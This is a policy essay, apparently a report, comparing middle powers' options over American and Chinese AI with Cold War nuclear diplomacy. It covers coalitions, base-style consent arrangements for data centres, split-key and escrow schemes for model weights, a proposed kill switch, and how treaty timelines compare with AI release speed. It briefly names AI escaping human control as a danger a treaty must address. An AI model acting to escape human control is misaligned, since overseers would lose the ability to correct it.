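The other threat is to go to a rival supplier. West Germany could work with France on nuclear weapons, but it could not have gone to Moscow, because the Soviet Union opposed a West German bomb even more than the United States did. But China wants other countries to use its AI. In this respect, AI is more like Cold War development aid. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, Egypt got the money from the Soviet Union.

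Washington and Beijing now have competing AI coalitions. Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, grew from seven signatories in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). In June, 35 countries signed a separate American declaration, the AI Opportunity Statement. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. A month later it had 38. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years and offered 30 countries a Chinese AI weather-warning system, according to PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*.

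The State Department drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to a Reuters report on the leaked draft in the Jerusalem Post (2026). The draft is undated and does not mention China, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". Washington had not sent the letter by 19 August, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

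Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals, was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and China's organisation. American officials had celebrated it in June as Pax Silica's first Central Asian member. Its decision to join the Chinese organisation as well alarmed Washington, but there is no public evidence that either side has offered it better terms as a result.

A threat by Japan, South Korea or Australia to join the Chinese camp would be hard to believe, since they rely on American military protection. They could still use Chinese open-weight models without joining that camp. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expects much of the world to move in that direction, at least on the margin (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)). American companies would lose some customers, but a foreign minister can't offer to stop a gradual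 shift by thousands of businesses in exchange for access to Mythos.

AI Frontiers argues that middle powers can balance between the superpowers while both are mainly trying to sell AI, but must choose one if both restrict it. The hardest case is when the United States restricts its best models and China sells cheap ones, because a country that chooses China may later need the American models for its security. The situation in 2026 is close to this, except that China is also considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models.

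Washington's threat is weak by Cold War standards. Kennedy could talk of withdrawing the troops that defended West Germany, whereas a country expelled from Pax Silica would lose access to shared investment opportunities. A country gains even less by signing the AI Opportunity Statement, which commits signatories only to a "common purpose" and "shared vision". The United States could do much more harm by withholding chips or models, but the passages Reuters quoted contain no such threat.

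They also promise nothing to loyal countries, and in Gerzhoy's theory a threat needs such an assurance to work. American officials announced the 35 signatures in the last week of June, and the European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)). The June order was still in force that week, so these governments sided with the United States while their citizens could not use Fable 5.

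## A say over use through consent clauses, air bases and data centres

Britain wanted help building its own nuclear weapons, and it also wanted a say over the use of American ones, because a war that Washington started could end with Soviet bombs on British cities. From 1943 it tried several ways to get the Americans to consult it before using them. Some gave it the power to refuse, while others gave it only a chance to object.

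A country that hosts American AI data centres resembles one that hosts American bombers, since it has the site and the technology belongs to someone else. But Britain mostly wanted to be able to stop the bombers based there from being used, whereas a country worried about losing access to AI wants to keep the data centres running.

### The consent clause

In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States agreed not to use the bomb against others "without each other's consent". On paper, this gave Britain a veto over American use anywhere in the world.

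In April 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, Britain's military representative on the Combined Policy Committee, told London that the Americans would soon need an answer about using the atomic bomb on Japan. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans 2023) describes only a minor discussion between Churchill and Sir John Anderson about what form consent should take. Churchill approved on 1 July. Three days later Wilson reported this to the committee, which "took note", according to the US State Department minutes.

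Nobody knows what a British refusal would have achieved. The Americans had the bomb and the aircraft, so Churchill would have had to rely on Truman to honour a secret agreement. Britain gave up the consent clause in January 1948, as part of a deal that allowed limited technical exchange.

### Bombers without a formula

Six months later, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Attlee let about sixty American B-29 bombers use three British airfields. The first deployment was for 30 days, but the Americans soon moved to 60-day and then 90-day rotations, according to U.S. European Command's *History of Bombers in Europe*. Brown writes that no explicit formula governed the deployment. The British did not know the American plan for an air war, so they could hardly plan their own defences.

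In November 1950, during the Korean War, Truman told reporters that possessing a weapon always implied considering its use. Attlee flew to Washington, and on 7 December Truman assured him that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, "it wasn't made any better by writing it down", as Jessup (1950) recorded in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*.

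The promise lasted a day. Truman's advisers had already recommended against any commitment restricting American action, and Robert Lovett now reminded him how much the Quebec clause had disturbed Congress. In the published communiqué, Truman expressed only a "desire" to keep Attlee informed of developments that might lead to the bomb's use. American officials then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they sent to Washington but kept it in their own files.

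British ministers did better when they asked only about the bases. In September 1951 the foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, told Dean Acheson how bad it would be if Britain learned only after a bomb had dropped that the Americans had used its bases. Acheson saw no difficulty in consulting Britain first, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*. But he would not accept a general limit, since the United States would obviously retaliate if someone bombed Chicago.

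The next month, the two governments agreed that using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision". Truman and Churchill published the wording in January 1952. Harold Macmillan later told Parliament that the understanding "depended upon no formal document", and that this was better than long negotiations over a treaty that might turn out worse (Hansard (1957)).

Anthony Eden accepted the distinction between the bases and the bomb when he met John Foster Dulles, the new secretary of state, in March 1953. He asked the administration to publicly reaffirm that use of the bases would be a joint decision. For the bomb, he wanted only Eisenhower's private promise to consult Britain, and said Britain was not seeking a veto. Dulles replied that such a promise could bind only Eisenhower (State Department's *Use of United Kingdom Bases and Consultation with the United Kingdom* (1953)).

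The consultations may still have had some effect. Jones (2011) argues in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation over Use of the Atomic Bomb* that the Americans were impatient with British caution but knew they would need allies in a general war, so British views had some power to restrain them.

### How real was the veto over bases?

American officials took the joint decision seriously in private. The National Security Council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952) advised the president to consult other governments before a nuclear attack, especially those "whose consent is required" for the use of their bases.

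The two governments worked out the procedure in Murphy and Dean's *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958), under which the two leaders would speak to each other personally before committing forces in Britain to an attack. But American commanders who had warning of a Soviet strike could send their alert bombers towards the targets before the leaders spoke, as long as the crews went no further than a set line without orders. The United States also kept the right to move its aircraft out of Britain, so a prime minister could refuse the use of an airfield without preventing the attack.

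The war with Iran in 2026 showed the strength and limits of this kind of veto. Britain at first refused Trump's request to use its bases, but American and Israeli forces attacked anyway on 28 February. The next day Keir Starmer agreed to let the bases be used for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", to destroy Iranian missiles in their depots or launchers (Reuters, 2026). On 20 March the government extended this permission to missile sites that Iran was using to attack ships, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate*.

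So Britain could withhold its bases but could not stop the war. It may not have been able to enforce its conditions either. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) casts doubt on whether anyone can separate defensive from offensive missions during a war.

### Thor's two keys

Britain's firmest veto was over Thor, an American missile with a range of 1,500 miles. Sixty were based at British airfields between 1959 and 1963. Britain owned the missiles and supplied the crews, while the United States kept "full" ownership and control of the warheads (UK government's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1958)).

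A launch needed a British officer's key to start the launch sequence and an American officer's key to arm the warhead. In *The Other Other Missiles of October*, Twigge and Scott (2000) think it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in a launch. They are less sure about the American veto. The missiles had no electronic locks, and in 1960 a British officer accidentally armed one by leaning on the American key switch.

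| Arrangement | What Britain could do | Veto or consultation? |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec clause, 1943–48 | Refuse consent to use of the bomb anywhere | A veto on paper, which Britain never used |
| Truman's promise, 1950 | Give its opinion | Consultation, at Truman's discretion |
| Joint decision on bases, from 1951 | Refuse the use of its bases | A political veto, with no physical lock |
| Thor, 1959–63 | Withhold its key | A physical veto over 60 missiles |

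Firmer vetoes covered less. The Thor missiles gave Britain no say over the rest of the American arsenal and little influence in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Macmillan was inclined to use the Thors to help avoid escalation, but Twigge and Scott find that the missiles played no part in the diplomacy.

### What a data-centre host controls

A government that hosts a data centre controls the land, the planning permission and the electricity supply, and it can send in inspectors or police. The company that runs the models controls the weights, decides when to update them and sets the rules for customers. The US government can override the company through export law. The US CLOUD Act also lets American authorities make American companies hand over data they hold abroad (Gupta, 2026, *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*).

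The terms that OpenAI announced for its overseas Stargate projects in 2025 reflect this division:

- In the United Arab Emirates, the local company G42 would build a one-gigawatt site, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.
- In Norway, the British company Nscale and the Norwegian group Aker would own a site near Narvik, with OpenAI as a customer. Norwegian start-ups and researchers would get priority access to computing capacity.
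- In Britain, OpenAI would run its models on Nscale's hardware for customers who needed the work to stay in the country.

These were statements of intent, which companies can scale back. Even if OpenAI carried them out in full, the hosts would gain computing capacity or a local service, but not the right to keep using a model after the US government ordered the company to withdraw it. The June order also covered Emirati users.

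A host can shut down the site, but it can't make the supplier keep the model running. Gupta also warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier keeps the service running but slows its responses, quietly makes the model less accurate or substitutes an older one, and the customer might never be able to prove it.

Turning the site off could still be a serious threat. The Americans could fly a bomber to another country in hours, and an AI company can copy a model's weights to another site almost as easily, but it cannot move a gigawatt of chips and power. The Emirati site could run roughly 700,000 H100 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. Losing that many would hurt the company if compute were scarce and its other sites were full. The host would also lose revenue and frighten off other investors.

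### Bases and data centres as targets

Brown writes that the British came to see the American bombs stored in their country as a possible reason for a Soviet attack. Countries that host data centres now have a similar worry. In the 2026 war, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, in what Gupta calls the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. In March Iran also named 18 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, as legitimate targets because they contributed to military action against it.

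Gupta thinks that designation is legally arguable. The US military used frontier AI on a large scale in the war, and in May the Pentagon announced agreements to put several of these companies' systems on its classified networks.

In one respect the Gulf states were worse off than Britain in the 1950s. A British minister could see bombers on a runway and had a recognised right to join the decision to use them. A government that hosts a commercial data centre may not know whether the models there are summarising invoices or choosing targets. It could ask for something like the 1951 understanding, requiring the company to get the government's agreement before using the site for military operations. It would also need a way to check compliance, which Starmer's difficulty with "defensive" missions suggests would be hard. Gupta recommends running military and civilian work on physically separate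 infrastructure under separate legal entities, which would make such a rule easier to enforce.

### Would a kill switch make Washington keep its word?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, has proposed a much more drastic form of allied control. It imagines a deal in which middle powers supply chips and the United States supplies frontier AI. Once the Americans have superintelligence, they may no longer need the chips and could break the deal. So allies would demand "kill switches" that let them destroy American data centres if Washington cut off their access. A related idea is to put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space. Forethought credits the kill switch to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and regards it as an option for much later, once governments understand how much is at stake.

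Britain's scientists and uranium gave it leverage only until the leading power had what it wanted. The proposed kill switch would give the junior partner leverage that lasted beyond that point.

The threat need not be certain to work. Washington would have reason to keep the deal as long as:

*chance that the ally acts × American loss if it does > American gain from breaking the deal*

Five American companies expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026. Even a 1 percent chance of losing data centres worth that much is an expected loss of $7 billion, which may be more than Washington would gain from cutting off one friendly customer.

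But an ally would be very unlikely to blow up American data centres because it had lost access to AI. Doing so would not restore its access. It would also be an act of war against a nuclear power and, for Japan or a European member of NATO, against the country that protects it. An American president could reasonably assume that a British prime minister who had lost access to a model would complain, negotiate and look for another supplier. If the chance of retaliation is practically zero, the threat won't deter the United States, however large the potential loss.

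An automatic switch would solve that problem but create a worse one. It might have destroyed the data centres on the first evening of the June order, and hackers or a hostile state could try to trigger it. The United States would also have a strong reason to disable the switch before breaking the deal, and superintelligence would presumably make disabling it easier.

Forethought also suggests training superintelligence to refuse to attack or dominate middle powers. This would not depend on an ally's courage. But Forethought acknowledges that the promise would be truly binding only if the United States permanently handed power to AI, and that this could seem insane to Americans.

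Smaller threats are more believable. The Dutch government could stop servicing chip-making machines, and the Norwegian government could cut power to a data centre on its territory. Either step would be costly, but neither would start a war, and either government could reverse its decision once Washington restored access.

### A second key for AI

A technical version of Thor's two keys looks feasible. A company could encrypt a model's weights and split the decryption key, so that the chips at a site would run the model only if both the company and the host government supplied their parts. The host could then stop the model from running at that site but could not stop copies elsewhere, just as Britain could block the launch of only the 60 Thor missiles based there. Cryptographers have known how to split keys since the 1970s, and some AI chips can already protect data while they process it.

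That would suit a government that wanted to keep its territory out of another country's war, but not one that feared a cutoff, because under two-key control either side can block use. Britain, for example, could not have launched a Thor missile without the American key.

To guard against a cutoff, a host would need a way to run the model without the company's continued cooperation. The company could leave an encrypted copy of the weights on machines that the host controls, and a third party could release the decryption key if the company withdrew service. Businesses already make similar escrow arrangements in case a software supplier goes bankrupt. The host would at least have a working model while it looked for a replacement. But American companies rarely give up control of their best weights, and the Commerce Department could forbid the release unless it had approved the arrangement in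 advance and was willing to honour that approval.

None of the announced Stargate terms includes either kind of key. A government that wants one should ask for it before granting the land and power. Chatham House advises countries to use such assets at the same stage to secure access. Attlee let the American bombers into Britain before agreeing how they could be used, and it took him more than three years to get a formula.

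## Brokering treaties, and whether they can keep up with AI releases

A middle power can also try to influence what the superpowers agree with each other, even without a bomb or an air base. In the 1960s, Britain helped bring about a treaty against nuclear tests, and Ireland, Mexico and Sweden shaped the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several governments want to do something similar for AI, but treaties may be too slow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took more than eight years, while Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 84 days after Fable 5.

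### Macmillan and the test ban

Talks on ending nuclear tests began in May 1955, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. By early 1963 both superpowers had strong reasons to want a ban. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, write that Kennedy hoped to stop China and others from getting the bomb, while Khrushchev worried about West Germany.

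Inspections were the main obstacle to agreement. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites on Soviet territory. They had reduced their demand from 20 visits a year to seven, but Khrushchev, who thought the inspectors would spy, offered three.

Harold Macmillan was not at the centre of these talks. In January 1963 he learned that American and Soviet officials were about to meet, and had to ask Kennedy whether Britain could take part, according to the U.S. State Department. Two months later, *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16* set out several ways to break the deadlock. Macmillan estimated that the Soviet Union had about 25 unexplained tremors a year, so seven inspections would give the West nearly a one in four chance of catching a single secret test, and three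 would give it a one in nine chance. He suggested letting unused inspections carry over to the next year.

He also wanted to offer Khrushchev a second agreement, against the spread of nuclear weapons, which would stop Germany from getting them. If a summit was too risky, Kennedy could send an emissary to Moscow, perhaps the diplomat Averell Harriman.

In *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, Kennedy replied that it would be awkward to agree on a number with Khrushchev before settling the other inspection issues, and proposed a joint letter instead. The text of 15 April, in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet* (1963), offered to send "very senior representatives" to Moscow and took up an idea from neutral countries, a quota of inspections covering several years. In June Macmillan told the Commons that this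 correspondence had led to plans for a mission in mid-July (Hansard, 1963). Harriman led the American team.

The mission produced a narrower treaty than the one Macmillan had argued for. Khrushchev dropped his opposition to a limited ban, which the United States had suggested in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, so it did not require inspectors. Macmillan therefore influenced the procedure more than the terms. He kept Kennedy trying when there were good arguments for waiting, and he proposed the kind of mission that eventually succeeded. Kennedy's conciliatory speech in June, which Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt, probably mattered at least as much as Macmillan's efforts.

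Britain acted as a go-between, but it also tested bombs itself, so it could offer to stop. No middle power could make a comparable offer to stop training frontier models.

### Ireland's four-year campaign

Ireland had no nuclear weapons program to give up when its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, argued at the United Nations in 1958 that each new nuclear state would make nuclear war more likely. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* reports that NATO countries feared his first proposal would interfere with American plans to share nuclear weapons with allies. Aiken withdrew his draft resolution and settled for a vote on one paragraph about the danger, which passed by 37 votes to none with 44 abstentions. Opposition politicians in Ireland said that "a tiny country" had no business giving opinions on such matters.

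He tried again every year. By 1961 the superpowers had moved closer to his position, and both mentioned the spread of nuclear weapons in their own disarmament declarations. Ronan (1961), in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a report by one of Aiken's diplomats, explains how the Irish turned this into a text that everyone could accept:

- They showed drafts to both camps before the session and collected objections.
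- To please the Soviet Union, they moved a reference to inspection from the main part of the resolution to the preamble.
- They did not mention American weapons on allied soil.
- France said it would have to abstain in a vote, so they arranged for the committee to adopt the resolution by acclamation.

The General Assembly adopted it the same way on 4 December 1961. A Swedish resolution that did touch on weapons stationed in other countries passed by 58 votes to ten, after the United States, Britain and other NATO members opposed it in committee.

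The Irish resolution called for a treaty in which nuclear states would not hand over their weapons to other states, and those states would not make or accept them. Washington and Moscow were already leaning toward this. Aiken turned a vague shared interest into a specific request that no state opposed on record. But he could not make the two powers act on it, and they spent much of the next five years arguing about the Multilateral Force, the proposed NATO nuclear fleet. Ireland stayed out of the detailed negotiations, which Aiken thought were a matter for the nuclear powers.

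### Eight countries in Geneva

The detailed talks took place in a disarmament committee in Geneva. Its original ten members, all from the two Cold War alliances, could not agree. The superpowers then invited eight neutral and non-aligned countries, as the Wilson Center's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968* recounts. These were Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden.

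The eight wanted the nuclear powers to accept obligations too. According to a declassified history by the US arms control agency (LBJ Library, 2025), both superpowers hoped the treaty would lead to disarmament but refused to link it to specific measures. In 1966 American diplomats headed off an Indian plan for a rival draft treaty that would have banned further production of fissile material for weapons. Some of India's ideas reappeared that August in a joint memorandum by the eight.

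A year later the superpowers presented a draft that mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) describes how Mexico then proposed, in September 1967, a separate article under which each nuclear state would negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" to end nuclear tests, stop making weapons and destroy its stockpile. The superpowers accepted an article but removed this list, leaving only Article VI's general promise to negotiate in good faith.

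Sweden got an explicit reference to nuclear disarmament into the article in February 1968. The Americans agreed mainly to secure non-aligned support for the treaty, according to a State Department telegram in the National Security Archive, *UK Views on Swedish Amendments*.

A wider group wanted regular review conferences, including Sweden, Italy, Romania and Japan, which was not on the committee. Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told the Americans that non-nuclear countries needed a way to check whether the nuclear powers had kept their promises. By early 1968 the draft had grown from eight articles to eleven, and one delegate credited the changes largely to proposals made in the committee, according to the ENDC record of the debate.

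These concessions committed the nuclear states to little. *Selected key documents from UK state papers*, a collection of British records, notes that negotiators paid little attention to Article VI compared with inspections and nuclear sharing in NATO. India wanted more and refused to sign. The 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022, according to the news agency IPS. Still, non-nuclear states have a legal commitment they can cite at a meeting every five years. Without Mexico and Sweden, they might have had only language in the preamble.

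### Summits without a shared interest

Britain took on a role like Aiken's in November 2023, when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from general-purpose AI (quoted in Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The summit commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three summits, but the agenda widened and the consensus weakened. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.

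None of these declarations creates legal duties. Natorski finds that agreements reached through AI diplomacy up to mid-2025 were almost always voluntary. Companies and campaigners attend the meetings, but governments still make the decisions, and only a few states take part consistently. The Bletchley declaration is closer to Aiken's early resolutions, which warned of a danger, than to his 1961 resolution, which called for a treaty.

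The United Nations scheduled its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026, a week after the United States lifted the June order. Chatham House wrote beforehand that the meeting faced "an impossible balancing act". Global rules would have no chance without the United States and its AI companies, but the Trump administration preferred bilateral deals. The previous month, Anthropic had repeated its call for a global pause in AI development, which the administration found unacceptable. Chatham House advised middle powers to use the dialogue to build cooperation among themselves. The dialogue was also due to present a new scientific report on AI, which might at least give governments a common set of facts.

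Direct talks between the United States and China have made little progress. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 Chatham House saw promising signs of further talks, but thought the two countries' race in AI would make it hard for them to agree on safety.

Aiken's campaign succeeded after the superpowers had begun to share his goal. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and saw a common interest in keeping other countries from getting them. They think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable situation would look like. A host country can help them discuss that, but it can't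 give them a common interest in an agreement.

### How many models fit into a treaty?

| Instrument | Proposal or first talks | Signature or adoption | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | May 1955 | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 4 December 1961 | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | May 1955, in the same talks as the limited ban | September 1996 | Not yet |
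| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | 1 August 2024, with some duties due in 2027 and 2028 |
| Bletchley declaration | June 2023, when Britain announced the summit | 1 November 2023 | Not legally binding |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | 2013 | None | None |

From the Irish resolution to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's entry into force took 3,013 days. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. At that rate:

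*3,013 days ÷ 84 days per release ≈ 36 releases*

If diplomats had begun negotiating a treaty about Fable 5 on the day it launched and worked at the pace of 1960s nuclear diplomacy, the treaty would have taken effect in September 2034, about 36 versions later. Counting versions is a crude measure, since a company can call a small update a new version, but at anything like this rate, a treaty about a particular model would be long out of date when it took effect.

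The pace may also change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, which had access to internal data, thinks most of the increase probably comes from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

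OpenAI's figures also support this. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's published record that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Recent lawmaking has not kept up with AI releases. The EU's AI Act took just over three years from proposal to entry into force, which is quick for a law of its size. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Some of these duties will first apply more than seven years after the European Commission proposed them.

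Talks on autonomous weapons have been slower still. Governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to start developing rules, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

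### Where the eight years went

Diplomats spent less than half of the 3,013 days writing the treaty, so the total alone doesn't show that treaties are too slow for AI. The superpowers took five years to agree tentatively on the central articles, in December 1966, and the dispute over the Multilateral Force took up much of that time. Diplomats then negotiated for nineteen months, largely about inspections and the demands of non-nuclear states. Governments took another 612 days to ratify the treaty and bring it into force, according to the dates in Nuke Watch's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968).

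The test ban shows how quickly countries can conclude a treaty once the main parties want one. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, and the negotiators agreed on a text on 25 July. ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016) attributes this speed to the nearly a decade of deliberation they could draw on. The US Senate approved the treaty in September, and it took effect on 10 October, according to the Nuclear Museum. That was 87 days after the talks opened, three more than the gap between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

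Much of the preparation had been technical. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. They concluded that about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. After their report, both sides could accept that atmospheric tests were hard to hide, though they still argued about underground ones. By 1963 they had also discussed partial bans several times and knew each other's objections.

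The negotiators finished quickly, however, because they left out underground testing, which they could not agree to ban. Such testing continued for three more decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, and governments did not complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996. France and China went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

A quick AI agreement would probably be just as partial. The easiest measures to agree on would be those that need no inspectors in a rival's data centres, such as emergency contacts between governments, which Chatham House lists among its minimum measures. A limit on the abilities of new models would be far more valuable, but it would run into the same inspection problem as the ban on underground tests.

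The research efficiency that *TasteVal* measured doubled about every three months. At that rate, it would roughly double in the 87 days the test ban took, and grow about elevenfold in the 312 days between the superpowers' August 1967 draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its signing. A treaty that named a fixed level of AI ability could be out of date before anyone signed it.

### Writing rules that can change

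One way round this is to put the procedures in the treaty and the numbers in a technical annex that members can amend more easily. The ozone agreements worked roughly like this. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to study the damage to the ozone layer but accepted no specific limits. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. Its members can tighten controls on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds all members without new ratification.

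Such a change takes effect six months after members receive formal notice of it. This is very fast for international law, but long enough for two new versions of Fable to come out. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission adjust the threshold of 10^25 operations without a new law, which is faster than legislating. Officials would still have to notice that a number was out of date and agree on a better one.

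The other problem is how an agreement should end. If governments limit AI development because it is dangerous, they need to know when it is safe enough to resume. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks for precedents in nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements and finds none that specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover what happens when a member wants to leave early. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members do not recognise that withdrawal.

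Finke imagines a treaty, signed by the NATO countries and China, that caps training compute. A good condition for raising the cap should accurately reflect the danger, be verifiable, leave states enough sovereignty that they don't cheat, and have worked before. No condition does well on all four. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is a much better guide to the danger, but there is no agreed way to measure it, and companies would have a strong incentive to satisfy whatever test governments chose.

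Finke therefore recommends settling the conditions later:

1. The cap applies from the start, for five years.
2. During that time, members set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions must deal with AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.
3. Members decide whether to accept them. If they cannot agree after five years, they may extend the cap by two years or end it.
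4. A member can leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

The notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement might buy enough chips to catch up, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. Four months is short by the standards of earlier treaties, but Anthropic replaced Fable 5 in less than three months.

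This design reverses the order of the ozone agreements by setting the restrictions first and the details later. This order suits a fast-moving technology because research would continue under the cap while governments negotiated. The design is weakest in the fifth year, when a government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. The cap might also need lowering over time because, as Finke acknowledges, training methods would keep improving.

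Two details of Finke's proposal affect middle powers. Finke suggests that if unanimity seems out of reach, the agreement of a designated group of members could be enough to move to the next phase. The United States and China would surely want to be in that group, but Canada or the Netherlands might be left out. Finke would also omit the right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Countries with many chips, such as Japan or the United Arab Emirates, could therefore make the agreement much harder to leave by joining it.

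### What to prepare, and for whom

Political openings for radical proposals tend to be short. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz also reviews, find that governments seriously considered international control of atomic energy only between about 1944 and 1951. An AI disaster might create another opening, as the Cuban missile crisis did for the test ban, but a broker that started work only then would probably be too late.

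Middle powers can prepare for a treaty in three ways. They can draft articles, leaving the numbers blank, and find out what each side objects to, as the Irish did. They can develop ways of measuring AI that American and Chinese scientists both trust, which would do for AI what the Geneva experts did for nuclear tests. And they can keep those scientists in contact when their governments are not speaking. In 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from both countries, who agreed on priorities for AI safety research. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on which dangers matter and what would count as solving them. A neutral government could organise such a survey cheaply.

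This preparation has to be kept up to date. The Irish formula of 1961 was still usable in 1968 because nuclear weapons had not fundamentally changed. A method for testing AI models may stop working within a year, so a government would have to fund the work continuously without knowing whether it would ever get a chance to use it.

Middle powers would also have to get their demands into the draft early, and whether they could would depend on what the treaty was for. Mexico and Sweden could win changes to the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it was pointless unless countries without the bomb signed it. The test ban needed only three governments, and the other members of the Geneva committee could join afterwards but had no part in the Moscow talks. The United States and China could likewise agree to slow down their own companies without asking anyone else. They would need other countries' signatures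 once they also wanted to stop those countries from training dangerous models.
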